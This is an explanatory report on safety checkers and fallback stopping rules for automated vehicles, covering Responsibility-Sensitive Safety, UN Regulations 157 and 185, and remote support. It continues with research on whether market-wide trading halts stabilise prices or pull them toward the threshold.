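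The guarantee depends on what the checker can detect. If the planner and the checker both rely on a camera that misses a pedestrian, both will treat the road as clear. Separate sensors reduce that risk, but their readings can conflict, and a checker that brakes whenever either sensor detects an object will stop the car unnecessarily more often. Engineers may then be tempted to weaken the checker. Uber had suppressed automatic braking in the test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

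*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of a well-known set of driving rules, cites simplex research and a 2020 proposal called Certified Control. In Certified Control, the main system must justify each proposed action by sending the checker evidence, such as laser measurements showing that the lane ahead is clear. The checker only has to test this evidence, which is easier than interpreting the whole scene. This helps when the planner has misjudged the scene, but not when the sensor supplies false measurements.

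### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A checker needs an exact definition of a safe distance. Time to collision isn't enough, because it is infinite when two cars travel at the same speed, even if they are only two metres apart at 108 km/h. If the car in front brakes, the one behind has almost no time to react.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which replaces part of road testing with a mathematical proof. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. They argued that road testing could never provide enough evidence of safety. Showing that a self-driving car causes at most one death in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to start again whenever the planning software changed.

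RSS also distinguishes between causing a crash and being involved in one. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't prevent all of them from hitting it. RSS therefore aims for the car never to cause a crash and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Its five informal rules are not to hit a car from behind, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on right of way, to be careful where visibility is poor, and to avoid a crash if the car can do so without causing another.

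For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

where

- d is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car
- v_r is the speed of the rear car
- v_f is the speed of the front car
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time
- a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that response time
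- b_min is the deceleration that the rear car will at least achieve once it brakes
- b_max is the greatest deceleration expected of the front car.

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, while the rear car keeps accelerating for ρ seconds and then brakes at only b_min. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during those ρ seconds, and the third gives its braking distance from its new, higher speed. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. The max(0, …) prevents a negative answer when the front car is much faster.

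Suppose that both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s²:

| | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the initial speed during the response | 15 m | 45 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 120.1 m | 136.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Minimum safe distance | 79 m | 127 m |

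One extra second of response time adds 48 metres to the stopping distance. The car would travel 30 of those metres at its initial speed, and the other 18 come from its acceleration and the longer braking distance that results.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a for up to ρ seconds, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this will not hit the car in front. The car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, d is just long enough for the proper response. That response ends with the car stopped or at a safe distance again, so the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. With several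 cars nearby, the checker calculates a limit on acceleration for each one and applies the strictest.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this reasoning by computer. It used KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about systems that combine software decisions with physical motion, to prove that cars following the RSS rules in one lane do not collide. It then translated the model into Python code in a way that preserved the proof, and derived monitors that check whether simulated cars behave as the model predicts. The proof and translation rule out errors in the algebra and in converting it to code, but the model's assumptions about the road could still be wrong.

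The formula assumes that the gap and both speeds are measured correctly, that the brakes achieve b_min, and that the front car does not reverse or slow down faster than b_max. Some of these assumptions can fail in ordinary traffic. For example, a car that crashes into a stationary lorry stops far more abruptly than any brake could stop it, so a following car that has kept the RSS distance may still hit it.

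### Cautious parameters and traffic flow

One objection to cautious settings is that they would disrupt traffic. The car would leave long gaps, other drivers would move into them, and the car would have to slow down again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that in the extreme case, where b_max is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as though it were standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible.

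The size of the problem depends heavily on the parameters. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time from the example with ρ = 0.5 s, for a lane full of five-metre cars all travelling at 30 m/s and keeping exactly the minimum distance.

| Parameters | Safe distance | Cars per hour in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 s, b_min = 4, b_max = 8 | 79 m | 1,280 |
| ρ = 1.5 s | 127 m | 820 |
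| b_min = 6 | 39 m | 2,450 |
| b_min = 8 | 19 m | 4,490 |
| b_max infinite | 135 m | 770 |

The objection is serious for the settings in the first row. A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, and those settings would cut its capacity by more than a third.

In reply, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set reasonable values, in effect an agreement about what drivers may expect of one another. The values could differ between automated cars and human drivers, and between dry and icy roads. An automated car can usually respond faster and brake more effectively than a person, so it could use a shorter response time (ρ) and a higher minimum braking rate (b_min). *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, similarly holds that the boundary between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular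 society accepts.

The figures support this reply for dry roads. With b_min at 6 m/s², the deceleration that UN Regulation 157 assumes for cut-ins, the lane could carry more cars than a busy motorway lane usually does. But every reduction in the safe distance depends on a stronger assumption, and the proof no longer covers the cases in which that assumption is false. A regulator who sets b_max at 8 m/s² accepts that a car may hit one that brakes at 10. RSS expresses this choice as an explicit number, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

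### Monitors for learned driving models

RSS does not depend on how the planner works, so it can also check a learned model. This is harder with an end-to-end model, which turns camera images and other sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Older driving software lists nearby objects with their positions and speeds, which a checker can put into the RSS formula. An end-to-end model may not produce such a list, and if it does, the list may contain the same mistake as the driving decision.

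One solution is to run a conventional system alongside the learned one. Nvidia, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, announced such a design for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in January 2026. An end-to-end model does most of the driving, while more traditional software acts as a guardrail. The car still needs an attentive driver as a further safeguard.

The parallel system detects objects separately, in many modern cars with a learned model of its own. Engineers can prove that the system applies its braking rule correctly, but they still have to measure how often it misses a pedestrian or brakes for a shadow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent subsystems to detect each object and testing each subsystem separately on recorded driving. If their errors are independent and each misses one object in 10,000, both will miss the same object only once in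 100 million. Fog or an unusual vehicle could mislead both at once, and the true rate would then be much higher.

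## How a driverless vehicle stops when it can no longer drive

If a sensor fails or the road floods, the automated driving system may be unable to continue. With nobody at the wheel, the system has to find a place to stop and wait. This response is called the fallback, and it should end in a minimal risk condition (MRC). Emergency braking, by contrast, lasts only seconds, and the vehicle can usually drive on afterwards.

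### From trigger to standstill

A typical fallback has four stages:

1. The vehicle detects a fault in itself, or detects that it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for.
2. If the design relies on a person who can take over, the vehicle asks that person to drive.
3. If nobody takes over, the system chooses a manoeuvre. It can stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or continue, often slowly, to a safer place.
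4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre and remains stopped.

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list 27 possible triggers. They wrote about private cars, but most of the triggers apply equally to robotaxis. The trigger matters because it often limits which manoeuvres are still possible:

| Trigger | What the vehicle may have lost | Effect on the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | Its view in one direction | It can't safely change lanes towards that side |
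| Computer or software fault | Its main planner | A simple backup may only be able to brake in the lane |
| Power failure | Everything, once the backup supply runs out | It has little time to reach a better place |
| Lost radio connection | Contact with remote staff | It can still drive to a safer place, but nobody can help from a distance |
| Fog, heavy rain or sudden ice | Visibility or grip | Driving on is risky, but other drivers may not see a stopped car |
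| Collision | Steering, brakes or knowledge of what is under the car | Moving may injure someone |

A motorway lane is usually the worst place to stop, because other traffic approaches so fast. The hard shoulder is usually the best place on a motorway. On slower roads, the difference between stopping in the lane and pulling over is smaller. But pulling over can also do harm. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over after a collision while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it.

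Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the triggers with up to eight experts, using yes-or-no questions to trace what could happen next. In most cases, the vehicle could begin the manoeuvre safely and reach an MRC. In some, it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits. Because the experts were brainstorming, the results show which failures are possible but not how often they happen.

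Researchers have judged a fallback by how often vehicles use it, how risky the stopping place is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. Suppose that one fleet's vehicles stop in a live lane once every 10,000 hours of driving and wait 30 minutes for help, while another's stop once every 1,000 hours and wait two minutes. Over 10,000 hours, the first fleet blocks a lane for 30 minutes and the second for 20, although the second stops ten times as often.

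### Handover timings in UN Regulation 157

UNECE, the UN body that oversees international vehicle rules, describes UN Regulation 157 as "the first regulatory step" for automated driving systems in traffic. The driver must stay available to take over, and the handover follows a fixed timetable:

| Time after the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car signals the driver to take over and keeps driving |
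| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes more urgent and includes a physical signal, such as vibration |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, the car starts the stopping manoeuvre and switches on its hazard lights |
| At standstill | The system switches off, and the car stays put until someone moves it manually |

The driver cannot use the system again until the vehicle is restarted. If the system detects that the driver is unavailable, for instance asleep, it gives a separate warning. If the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, the system must begin the handover request.

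During the stopping manoeuvre, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². This is gentler than emergency braking and gives following drivers more time to react. The car may brake harder very briefly to get the driver's attention, or when there is a severe failure.

The table assumes that the car keeps its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s²:

| Initial speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
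|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request for the driver to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, this means at least half a kilometre ahead. In a severe failure, the system may not keep working over that distance, so the regulation lets it start the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

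The original regulation required the car to stop in its own lane, which could leave it standing in motorway traffic. Later amendments allow a system that can change lanes to move the car to a safer place.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for automated driving systems, including those in vehicles with no driver. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), countries approved identical requirements in two votes, under separate international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition of approvals.

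Neither set of rules was binding on manufacturers in early December 2026. A formal notice dated 30 July gives members of the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation 185 (United Nations, 2026). Regulation 185 takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation becomes binding in a country only when that country writes it into its own law.

The rules distinguish between systems that need a "fallback user", a person who can take over on request, and systems that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that a system with a fallback user must check that the user is ready before handing over control. If the user is unavailable or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". A system without a fallback user must do this without first requesting a takeover.

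The rules specify when the vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarizes a proposed explanation of the rules, describes a vehicle that has stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. Its examples of stopping places range from the vehicle's current lane to the nearest parking space. This fits the general approach of the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

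SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that automated driving systems, with or without a fallback user, must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their design conditions. This was meant to correct a suggestion that systems without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. However, the reporting requirements do not enforce this aim. Manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but SAE's *ADS* (2026), another proposal, notes that they need not report reaching that condition in an unsafe place. The regulation does not define an unsafe place.

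According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, requires a Level 3 car to be able to change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre and to aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A Level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

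Rules for driving again after such a stop are less developed. The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles lets a vehicle leave an MRC once its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. An international standard, ISO 23793-1, always requires human involvement, according to Kröger and Brettin. They found no detailed procedure in the regulations they examined, and no instructions for removing a vehicle whose fault remains. In September 2026, the UK submitted a paper to the UN working group with open questions about how to define a mitigated risk condition, which features should switch off afterwards and what duties the manufacturer still has, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

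### Does stopping in a live lane count?

SAE's standard defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes this definition and warns that such a condition is not a safe state if its risk exceeds what people accept. A car whose steering has failed may have to stop in the middle lane of a motorway, where it is still in danger.

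The UN drafters used "mitigated" instead of "minimal", and during the final edits in May 2026 they replaced a remaining "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs records the edit but gives no reason. The drafters most likely wanted to be accurate, since a vehicle can reduce risk without reaching the lowest possible risk, and "minimal" can easily suggest that the result is safe.

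In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith called the prospect of this change unfortunate. He has campaigned for four years to add a minimum standard for stops to SAE's definition. Without one, a company could claim that almost any vehicle that can brake had reached an MRC. A regulator could interpret "minimal" as a duty to look for the best available place to stop, whereas "mitigated" seems to require only some improvement.

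A minimum standard would also affect whether a system qualifies as Level 4, which requires the system to handle its own failures. Smith argues that a vehicle belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better classification. Smith wrote the article in response to a San Francisco power cut during which Waymo's robotaxis appeared to stop in lanes and intersections.

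The main difficulty is that stopping in the lane is sometimes the right choice. A vehicle that has lost its steering, or that may have someone underneath it, should not move to the roadside just to meet a definition. Smith's comparison with a human driver largely resolves this, because a sensible driver would also stop in the lane. Stopping there is much harder to justify when a working vehicle merely can't determine how to handle a dark traffic signal. China's standard makes a similar distinction for Level 3 cars by tying stops in the lane to severe failures.

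Kröger and Brettin suggest a stricter approach, in which a vehicle would not drive anywhere its fallback could leave it in an unacceptable position. This would prevent many bad stops, but it could also exclude long bridges, tunnels and narrow roads without a shoulder, even if the vehicle drives well there. How much of the road network it excluded would depend on how much risk regulators accept, and Kröger and Brettin do not propose a figure.

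### What remote staff can do

A "driverless" vehicle often has people supporting it from a control centre. A UK paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs in October 2026 divides their work into four categories:

| Category | What the remote person does | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet management | Observes the vehicles | The automated system |
| Remote assistance | Provides information or advice | The automated system |
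| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The remote person |
| Remote termination | Disables automated driving features until someone lifts the order | Nobody, once the vehicle has stopped |

A vehicle that receives remote assistance still controls its own movement, so a short break in the connection need not cause a crash. But the vehicle may have to wait for advice before it can proceed. It may also reject the advice, a possibility Smith thinks has received too little attention.

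After a fallback, the remote operator has to find out what went wrong, check the surroundings and decide whether the vehicle should stay, rejoin traffic or move slowly to a better place. Kröger and Brettin note that the operator relies mainly on the stranded vehicle's sensors, which may have caused the stop. Moving the vehicle can make matters worse if the connection drops halfway or the fault makes it swerve. The operator may have been watching an uneventful screen for hours before making this decision.

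The operator's powers vary by country, but under both German and Swiss rules the operator reviews manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. In Germany, the operator can also suggest an alternative if the vehicle requests one. In Switzerland, only someone on site may move the vehicle away if the system cannot.

Staffing is also a limit, because one event can trigger requests for help from many vehicles at once. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute, enough for a normal load of 30. If a power cut raises the load to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 vehicles are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant. The real delay could be longer, since stopped robotaxis can block one another and generate more requests. Smith therefore wants companies to manage the fleet as a whole, so that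 staff can first free the vehicles that are blocking others.

Waymo attributed some of its delays in San Francisco to a backlog of requests for remote help. More staff would shorten the queue, but a vehicle that can pull over before asking for help would do less harm while it waits. The UN group has left remote assistance for its next phase. The UK paper suggests that phase could include requirements for how a vehicle should behave when expected remote support does not arrive.

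### Orders from police, firefighters and regulators

A vehicle that is working perfectly may still need to stop or leave, for example because firefighters are closing a street. The UN rules require automated driving systems to have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from road-safety officials. Examples in proposed guidance include pulling over, moving out of the way and avoiding a particular road. The manufacturer may rely on remote staff or let the official drive, so the vehicle doesn't have to follow every instruction by itself.

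California law also lets emergency officials send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message", which marks out an area that its vehicles must leave or avoid. The manufacturer has two minutes to pass this instruction to its fleet. State rules give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from a first responder.

The two-minute limit applies to issuing the direction, so vehicles may still be in the area when it expires. At 40 km/h, a robotaxi can travel 1.3 kilometres in that time. Companies had objected that an earlier draft went beyond the law, and California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department changed its definition of an "avoidance area" to match the statute. A vehicle that has already broken down inside the area may need someone to remove it. California has a separate category, "vehicle immobilization", for driverless vehicles that need manual intervention, such as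 a person getting in to drive or a remote driver taking over.

Regulators can also take a fleet off the road by suspending its permit, as California did with Cruise in 2023. Remote termination disables vehicles faster, but the UK's September paper lists it among the causes of a mitigated risk condition. An order sent to every vehicle at once could therefore leave many stopped in traffic, unless each first drives to a suitable place.

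California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) discusses a case in which officials direct a heavy automated lorry off a closed motorway and onto a detour. If the detour is outside the lorry's design conditions, the order may trigger a fallback in which the lorry stops instead of following the route.

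## What trading halts have done to prices

A trading halt prevents investors from selling their shares until the market reopens, much as a driverless taxi that stops in traffic holds up the cars behind it. Economists disagree about whether halts help or harm prices. The question is hard to settle partly because a halt can affect prices before it happens, since traders know the threshold and can act on it while the market is still open.

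### The case for a pause

Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, traced crashes to the limits of ordinary orders. In an ideal market, each trader would know what everyone else wanted to buy and sell before deciding how much to buy. In a real market, someone who sends a market order doesn't know what price it will get, and someone who sends a limit order has to choose the worst acceptable price without knowing why others are selling. This missing information matters little on a normal day, but when a very large number of sell orders arrives at once, it can cause the price to move far from its proper level.

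Suppose a pension fund needs cash and sells shares worth $98 each until the price reaches $92. A potential buyer can't tell whether the fall reflects bad news or a seller in a hurry, or whether an order sent now will trade at $92, $85 or $99. The buyer waits, and the price falls further. A trading halt gives the buyer time to find out and to place an order in the reopening auction. Greenwald and Stein concluded that well-designed circuit breakers may help a market absorb such shocks.

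This argument applies to temporary shortages of buyers, like the one in the 2010 flash crash. If bad news has made the shares less valuable, a pause can only delay the fall. Evidence from one small stock market in October 1987 fits this distinction. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) found that halts there reduced both the initial price loss and the surplus of sell orders at the next day's opening, but did not affect prices in the long run.

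### The magnet effect

The main argument against halts is that traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins, which pushes the price toward the threshold and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Subrahmanyam set out the first formal model of it in 1994.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, developed a fuller model. They compared two versions of the same market, one with a circuit breaker and one without, in which some investors are more optimistic about shares than others. The effect builds up as follows:

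1. The optimists hold more of the shares, partly with borrowed money.
2. While the market is open, they can reduce their holdings as prices fall, so the borrowing is manageable.
3. During a halt they can't sell. An investor who has borrowed $80 to buy $100 of shares is insolvent after a 20% fall, so the optimists want to hold much less by the time trading stops.
4. Someone else has to hold those shares. The remaining buyers are more pessimistic and will take them only at a lower price.
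5. Investors foresee this lower price. The closer the index gets to the threshold, the more they want to sell before it arrives.

The model makes several testable predictions. Prices should become more volatile as they near the threshold, with volatility rising fastest in the last stretch. Sharp falls should become more common than sharp rises, and trading volume should increase. Share prices should also be somewhat lower overall, because a halt is always possible.

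Higher volatility can by itself make a halt much more likely. If the index moves at random with no upward or downward trend, the chance that it reaches the threshold in the time left is

P = 2Φ(−x/σ)

where x is the distance to the threshold, σ the standard deviation of the index's movement over that time, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution.

| Distance to threshold | σ over the next hour | Chance of a halt within the hour |
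|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 32% |

If fear of a halt raises σ from 1% to 1.5%, a halt becomes four times as likely. But the last row involves no magnet effect. An index close to the threshold often reaches it simply because it is close, so to establish a magnet effect, researchers have to show that traders behave differently there.

In a second model, from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, investors' expectations of a halt also produce a magnet effect. The paper suggests that a halt triggered by high volatility rather than a particular price would have weaker side effects, since traders would have no fixed price to move toward.

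### Tests near the threshold

American market-wide halts are too rare for ordinary statistics, so Chen and colleagues studied how the market behaves as it approaches one. They used transactions in E-mini index futures from 2013 to 2020 to calculate how far the market was from the next threshold at each moment. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school, the results broadly matched the model. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose and price falls became more likely. Volatility rose faster in the last part of the approach.

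This method uses many days when the market fell but trading was not halted. Its weakness is that an index near the threshold has just fallen a long way, and large falls make markets volatile even without a circuit breaker. Kim (2026), in *The Ex-ante Effects of Circuit Breakers*, a master's thesis at KAIST in South Korea, applied a similar method to Korean index futures up to May 2025. Kim controlled for the date, the time of day and how far prices had fallen from their average over the previous 21 days.

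| | KOSPI 200 futures | KOSDAQ 150 futures |
|---|---|---|
| Average volatility, as a daily rate | 0.71% | 1.10% |
| Rise in volatility for each percentage point nearer the threshold | 0.09 points | 0.15 points |
| Rise in the odds of a fall in the next minute, for each point nearer | 2.2% | 2.7% |

The effects are statistically clear but small. By these estimates, if the chance of a fall in the next minute is 50% when the index is eight points from the threshold, it rises to about 54% or 55% at the threshold. A small bias in every minute can still add up over an afternoon. In the last percentage point before the threshold, KOSDAQ futures became far more volatile, although that estimate is imprecise, and KOSPI futures showed no clear extra increase. Kim suggests that the magnet effect is stronger on KOSDAQ because fewer orders are waiting there and trading costs more.

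Results from other markets are mixed. According to Kim's review, Hsieh and colleagues found that shares in Taiwan became more likely to fall as they approached their daily price limits. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, covered 33 empirical studies from 1997 to 2019, of which 21 supported the magnet effect. That count combines studies of market-wide halts with studies of limits on single shares, which work differently.

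Abad and Pascual's 2007 study of the Spanish stock exchange is one of those that found no magnet effect. Prices tended to reverse as they neared the limit. This may be because a share that reached the limit went into an auction of only a few minutes, and investors have little reason to fear such a short interruption. That explanation would fit Chen and colleagues' model, in which the harm comes from being unable to trade.

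### China's two halts in January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both thresholds triggered on the first day and again on the fourth:

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
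| First halt, at 5% | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumed | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Market closed, at 7% | About 1:33 p.m. | About 9:59 a.m. |

When trading resumed, a further fall of only two percentage points in the index would close the market until the next day. Anyone who needed to sell that day had to do it immediately, and the market stayed open for about six minutes the first time and two the second. Regulators suspended the rule from 8 January.

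This is probably the most striking real example of what the magnet effect predicts, but the yuan was also falling, manufacturing data were weak, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Jian and colleagues looked for the effect in Chinese index futures. According to Kim's summary, neither volatility nor the chance of a fall increased significantly near the threshold, but sudden price jumps became more frequent.

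Two other studies were more critical of the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to speculation. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that reached their daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. Because those shares were rising, the result suggests that buyers were also hurrying to trade before the market closed.

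Abolishing the rule did not end the decline. The CSI 300 rose 2% on 8 January but lost about a fifth of its value over the month. The circuit breaker therefore explains the speed of the two collapses better than why the market was falling.

The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, the only time its market-wide breaker triggered before 2020. Trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points. Less than half an hour after trading resumed, the Dow's loss reached the next threshold of 550 points, which closed the market early. The thresholds were then worth about 4.5% and 7%, almost as close together as China's. The current American thresholds of 7% and 13%, and the Korean ones of 8% and 15%, leave more room for prices to fall after the first halt before triggering a second.

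### The pauses of 24 August 2015

Pausing one security can also make it harder to price another. On 24 August 2015, American markets opened sharply lower after Chinese shares had fallen more than 8%. SEC staff counted 1,278 LULD pauses in 471 securities that day. Exchange-traded funds and similar products accounted for 1,058 of the pauses.

An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares and trades like a share itself. Market makers keep its price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They need reliable prices for both to do this. That morning, many shares on the NYSE opened late, and LULD had paused others. Market makers became less willing to trade the funds, and some funds' prices collapsed.

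Two large funds both held the shares in the S&P 500, but one fell by less than 8% at its lowest point and the other by about 26%. News about the companies cannot explain the gap, because both funds owned the same ones. Comparing the two funds therefore gives researchers an unusually good estimate of what a price should have been.

It is much harder to say how much of the gap the pauses caused. A shortage of buyers both lowers a fund's price and triggers a pause, so low prices and pauses would occur together even if the pauses did no harm. But the pauses certainly did not restore order quickly, since the affected securities averaged 2.7 pauses each. If a fund reopened at a price far from the value of its holdings, LULD based its new price band on that price, so a move back toward the holdings' value could trigger another pause.

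Exchanges responded in 2016 by changing the first reference price for stocks that do not trade in the opening auction. Another change, in 2017, made all exchanges wait for the main exchange's auction before resuming trading. That auction now has to produce a price within a set range. If it can't, the pause continues for another five minutes and the range widens. This can make a single pause longer but should make a second one less likely.

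Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that suspending a share may not improve trading in that share, but helps to prevent poor trading conditions from spreading to others when the market is falling. The two cases are compatible because a single halt can stop traders from reacting to one misleading price, while hundreds of halts at once can remove prices that traders need.

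### The American halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker triggered four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, each time at the 7% threshold:

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close | Next trading day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% | Up 4.9% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% | Up 9.3% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12.0% | Up 6.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% | Up 0.5% |

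These falls came from investors reacting to the pandemic and, on 9 March, also to a collapse in the oil price, not from a malfunctioning program. Three of the halts began within five minutes of the open, so selling had little time to build up during the session as prices approached the threshold.

On 9 March, an earlier limit had already delayed some selling. investingLive's *US equity futures circuit break triggered* (2020) reported that E-mini futures had fallen 5% overnight, the most that the rules then allowed. Investors who wanted to sell at lower prices had to wait until the stock market opened at 9:30 a.m. The trading firm Optiver, in *Market-wide circuit breakers*, criticised such limits because they prevent investors from hedging overnight. Optiver has an interest in fewer restrictions, but the sequence of events supports its point. CME has since widened the overnight limit to 7%.

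Opinions differ on whether the halts helped. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that they had calmed the market without causing harm. Optiver also thought exchanges had coordinated them exceptionally well. But Hui Chen, an economist who helped develop the magnet-effect model, told Vereckey that the data showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 approached the threshold. Chen thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

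Closing prices don't show whether the halts reduced the falls. The index finished below the 7% threshold on three of the four days, so the halts did not stop the falls, but it might have fallen further without them. It also rose after each of the four days, and observers have often taken such recoveries as proof that a halt worked. According to *Circuit breakers* (Moser, 1990), newspapers declared the system a success in July 1990 because the Dow rose 60 points after reaching a limit.

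Days without a halt offer a rough comparison. The S&P 500 closed more than 7% down on 29 September, 9 October, 15 October and 1 December 2008, and the rules at the time did not stop trading on any of those days. The index rose by 4% to 5% on the next trading day in three cases and fell about 1% in the other. Recoveries are therefore common after very large falls, with or without a halt. Eight days are too few to reveal a difference, and the two crises also differed in many other ways.

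Winkelmann (2025) applied a stricter test to E-mini futures, estimating the price that the news alone would have justified and comparing it with the price after a pause. CME's pauses in these futures are short and more frequent than market-wide halts. After news that set off a pause, prices took longer to reach their new level and tended to overshoot it. The result depends on how well the model estimates the justified price, but it supports the view that pauses can be harmful when the news is real.

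### South Korea's repeated halts in 2026

South Korea has provided far more cases than any other market. According to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026), the exchange halted KOSPI only six times from 2000, when it introduced circuit breakers, until the end of 2025. It halted KOSPI ten times between early March and 6 November 2026.

The first two halts came on 4 and 9 March, during the war between the United States and Iran. The next six were on 8, 23 and 26 June and 7, 13 and 29 July. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) counted the last of these as the eighth. The ninth came between 29 July and 6 November, when the tenth occurred.

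News preceded these falls too. In June, The Korea Times' *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) pointed to losses in American chip shares and a strong jobs report that raised fears about interest rates. Later reports cited new strikes between the United States and Iran in July, doubts about technology companies' spending on AI, and the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections, which investors feared would slow the building of data centres. None of these reports blamed a faulty trading program.

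Prices fell further after some of the halts. On 4 March, the exchange stopped KOSPI trading at 11:22 a.m., according to Asia Business Daily. Financial News' *Korean stock market tumbles... KOSPI and KOSDAQ plunge over 10%* (2026) reported that the index was at one point 12.65% below its previous close that afternoon. MoneyWeek's *Stock market circuit breaker* called the drop the largest one-day fall in KOSPI's history. On 23 June, the halt began at about 2:33 p.m., less than an hour before the close, and the index ended the day down 9.99%, according to Park's *The Backlash from Semiconductor Overconcentration… KOSPI Plummets 9.99%, Triggering Circuit Breaker*.

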